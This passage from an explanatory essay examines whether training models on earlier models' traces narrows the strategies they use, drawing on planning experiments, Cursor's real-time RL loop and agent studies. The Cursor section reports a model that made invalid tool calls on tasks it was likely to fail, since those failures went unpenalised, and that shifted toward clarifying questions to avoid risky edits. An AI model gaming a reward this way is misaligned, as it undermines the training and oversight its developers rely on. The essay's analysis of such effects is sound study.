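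| Puzzle | Average solved, original | Average solved, generation 5 | Solved at least once in three runs, original | Solved at least once in three runs, generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 154.0 | at most 146 | at least 212 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 205.6 | at most 121 | at least 256 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 96.6 | at most 80 | at least 115 |

Coverage within three runs therefore rose for every kind of puzzle, but this is limited evidence against entrenchment. If each run repeated the whole loop, the fifth-generation figures pool three separately trained models rather than measure one model's coverage. Three attempts are also far too few to reveal most crossovers, which appeared in the mathematics experiments only after dozens of attempts or more.

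Corrêa and colleagues also ran the loop for ten generations and saw no clear signs of model collapse. But they tracked performance, which would not have revealed a loss of variety.

### What a rule for choosing traces can do

Keeping only the shortest valid plan for each task selects more strongly than keeping every valid plan. Suppose a developer has four valid plans for every task, and 80% of plans use strategy A while 20% use strategy B. If A's plans are always shorter, a B plan is kept only when all four use B. The chance of that is 0.2⁴, so B's share of the training data drops from 20% to 0.16%. Keeping one plan at random would leave B's share at 20%. Both datasets contain only correct solutions, so checking for errors wouldn't reveal the difference.

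A rule can have this effect without mentioning strategies. Corrêa and colleagues note that one simple method solves every Blocksworld task: put all the blocks on the table, then build the target. A plan that leaves some blocks in place can be shorter, and the shortest-plan rule would choose it whenever both are available. A model trained this way could lose the general method, which it may need when a shorter plan is hard to find.

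The same kind of rule can also preserve a strategy that is better on some tasks. Suppose B gives shorter plans on a fifth of the tasks and A on the rest. With four valid attempts per task, B makes up about 12% of the selected data, and almost all of B's examples come from the tasks where its plans are shorter. A successor that learned to recognise those tasks could benefit more from B than its predecessor did, despite using it less.

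The rule had less to choose from in the actual experiment. The first five Blocksworld models, including the original, produced about 584 valid traces for 356 tasks, or about 1.6 per task. Plans from different generations for the same task also often had the same length. Any narrowing was therefore probably much milder than in the four-attempt example.

Developers may be reluctant to give up such rules. Corrêa and colleagues report, without giving figures, that keeping several traces per task and breaking ties at random both made performance worse. They also note that users may apply a similar rule, because people are more likely to adopt code that is simple or elegant. In that case, the preference is already in the data before the developer selects anything.

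### Live training at Cursor

Cursor runs a much faster loop. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains its coding model on users' reactions, in an account that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. One cycle takes about five hours:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
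2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of evaluations, including CursorBench, to catch regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes live, and the next cycle uses its interactions.

This loop is closer to GRPO than to the planning experiment because it penalizes unwelcome outputs instead of just dropping them from the data. The short cycle keeps the training data close to what the current model would produce. Jackson and colleagues prefer this because training on an older model's outputs is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. But it may preserve less variety, since in the softmax example the more common correct answer increased its lead when the model trained on fresh samples, but not when it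 trained on a fixed set.

Frequent updates also let small changes compound. If every cycle raised the ratio of a common method to a rare one by just 1%, thirty days of five-hour cycles would multiply that ratio by about 4.2. If the rare method started with 20% of uses, it would end up with less than 6%, though any two consecutive versions would look almost identical. These numbers are invented, and Cursor has published nothing that would show whether this shift occurs.

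Cursor has published results from an A/B test on Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. More importantly, none of these figures measures whether the model lost alternative solutions. An edit can stay in the code whichever method produced it, and a user who is satisfied with one solution has no reason to ask whether the model could have found another.

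How logs are scored can change a model's behaviour. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. The model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then not penalised. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

In the other case, the reward depended partly on the quality of the model's edits, and a response without an edit was not penalised. The model started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell. Jackson and colleagues write that this share would have dropped steeply without intervention. They noticed the fall because they were monitoring how often the model edited code, and they changed the reward to stabilise the edit rate. Monitoring that rate would not reveal a shift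 from one way of editing to another.

Cursor is also exploring versions of the model for particular organisations or types of work. This might preserve more strategies across the product, since a single model would no longer be trained as a compromise between different groups of users, but the range of strategies within each version could still narrow.

### Strategies pruned over thirteen versions

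The most direct study of strategies in a self-training loop is *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026). Three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to free storage space on a network of simulated Linux computers. Each copy explored its surroundings, listed possible strategies and wrote code to carry them out. If an attempt gained space, its whole trace went into the training data for the next version. Each new version was the original model trained afresh on the collected traces, plus some older examples to limit forgetting.

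All three lineages followed the same procedure up to version 5. After that, Terese trained on all earlier datasets, Miri on the three most recent and Katalin on the three that had performed best. The table shows the share of storage that each lineage freed in separate test runs, and its final scores on HumanEval, a programming test. The original model scored 77.6% and 85.4% on HumanEval.

| Lineage | Space freed, version 1 | Version 5 | Version 13 | HumanEval pass@1, version 13 | HumanEval pass@4, version 13 |
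|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | 3.1% | 12.8% | 16.6% | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Miri | 3.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| Katalin | 4.3% | 8.9% | 5.7% | 74.2% | 79.9% |

Dodgson and colleagues mapped the strategies by similarity of meaning and found that the models abandoned or merged far more than they added. They describe a "visible rut" in the Miri lineage, where strategies clustered around one path and only occasionally departed from it. We would expect this pattern from entrenchment, and it appeared while performance improved.

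The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. Dodgson and colleagues define a formula for strategy diversity but report no values for it, and their text still has an unfilled placeholder where it should name the method for grouping strategies. Some of the merging is also harmless, since "clear cache" and "clean out cache" are essentially the same strategy. On HumanEval, each lineage solved five to nine fewer problems within four attempts than the original model. But first-try accuracy also fell, so this looks more like ordinary forgetting than a trade of coverage for reliability.

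It is also hard to tell what the different training sets contributed, because there was only one lineage of each kind. At version 5, before their procedures differed, Terese already freed about twice as much space as Miri. Chance in the early rounds apparently had a large and lasting effect, much as it did in the toy models of drift.

By version 6, Terese's code never worked on the first try, and it relied on up to three rounds of error correction. Dodgson and colleagues interpret this as deliberate failure to gain information from error messages. The way the logs were scored may also explain this change, and more simply. Every step of a successful trace entered the training data with equal credit, including the code that failed. The models were therefore imitating failed first attempts, and traces with more corrections supplied more examples of failed code.

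### Agents that stay with their first method

*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether the traces of current agents contain many alternative strategies to begin with. It examines 1,338 attempts by AI agents to improve a small language model within ten hours. It counts an agent as changing strategy when it switches to another training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages, but not when it only changes settings such as the learning rate.

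The agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of adjacent training experiments, or 2.1%. The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code started with full fine-tuning in 71.9% of cases, while Codex CLI started 89.5% of the time with a method that trains only a small part of the model's parameters. Even on AIME 2025, where final scores stayed close to zero, no agent switched more than about 11% of the time.

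Lim and colleagues then tested whether the agents lacked information by adding a second agent that diagnosed problems and made suggestions. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions for adjusting its current strategy and none of the 21 for changing strategies. In another test, they copied a run at its midpoint and told the agent in the copy to switch to a specific alternative. The redirected run beat the original run on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time.

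This resembles the Countdown result, but it does not show where the fixed defaults came from. Training on earlier models' traces could produce them, but so could pretraining data, ordinary reinforcement learning or the instructions built into each tool. Staying with a method that works is also often sensible under a ten-hour limit. The redirected runs don't rule out this explanation, because Lim and colleagues chose the alternative and the moment to switch, and copied only one run per benchmark.

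If a developer trained a successor on these traces, the training data would contain very few examples of an agent abandoning one strategy for a better one. Selecting the traces with the best final scores wouldn't add any.

### What a developer would have to log

No published experiment seems to track both strategies and success over many attempts across successive versions of a deployed model. Developers already have much of the data for one, but their logs would need to include failed and discarded attempts as well as the traces selected for training. Developers would also need to record which version produced each trace, why they kept or dropped it, and whether the method came from the model or the user.

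The most informative measurement would be a method's share at successive points in the loop.

| Where the developer measures the share | What a drop from the previous row would point to |
|---|---|
| All of the predecessor's attempts | (starting point) |
| Its successful attempts | The method works less often |
| The traces kept for training | The selection rule |
| The successor's attempts at the same tasks | The training itself |

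Under the rule that always prefers A, for example, B's share would be 20% in the first two rows and 0.16% in the third. The successor needs to attempt the same tasks because a method can also become rarer when users bring fewer tasks that call for it.

Someone has to label the strategies, and rare ones are easy to miss. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counted the distinct strategies that four models used on 20 mathematics problems. The total rose from 144 in the first run to 167 after a second and 177 after a third. A developer who ran each version once could mistake an unsampled strategy for a lost one. Larger logs make it easier to tell a real decline from chance. If a strategy's share falls from 1% to 0.5%, 1,000 labelled traces from each version would contain about ten and five examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 traces each, the counts would be about 100 and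 50, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

Strategy shares alone don't show whether the successor can solve fewer problems. To find out, the developer would have to keep a fixed set of tasks out of training and give every version of the model hundreds of attempts at each task. Yang's calculations suggest that such a test needs thousands of tasks to detect losses of the size seen in mathematics. Giving the successor the first steps of a method it no longer uses would then show whether it can still carry out that method.

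To test whether the loop causes a loss, a developer would need to train several successors from the same base model. One would train on the traces the usual rule selects, one on an equal number of successful traces chosen at random, and one on no deployment traces. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of the rule, and comparing them with the third would show what the deployment data contribute. Each version would need several runs over several generations, because Terese and Miri diverged widely under identical procedures.

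The logs also have to contain enough attempts with uncommon methods to show how well those methods work. A standard way to estimate the success of a different policy from old logs is to reweight each attempt:

estimated success = average of (reward × probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy)

If the predecessor used strategy B in 0.2% of attempts and the new policy would use it in 20%, each B trace gets a weight of 100. Only about 20 of 10,000 attempts would be B traces, so an observed success rate of 60% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. If the predecessor never used B, reweighting could not help. Assigning B at random to 1% of suitable tasks would yield about 100 traces and cut the standard error to 5 points. Some users would get worse answers unless the developer ran the extra attempts in the background and checked them automatically.
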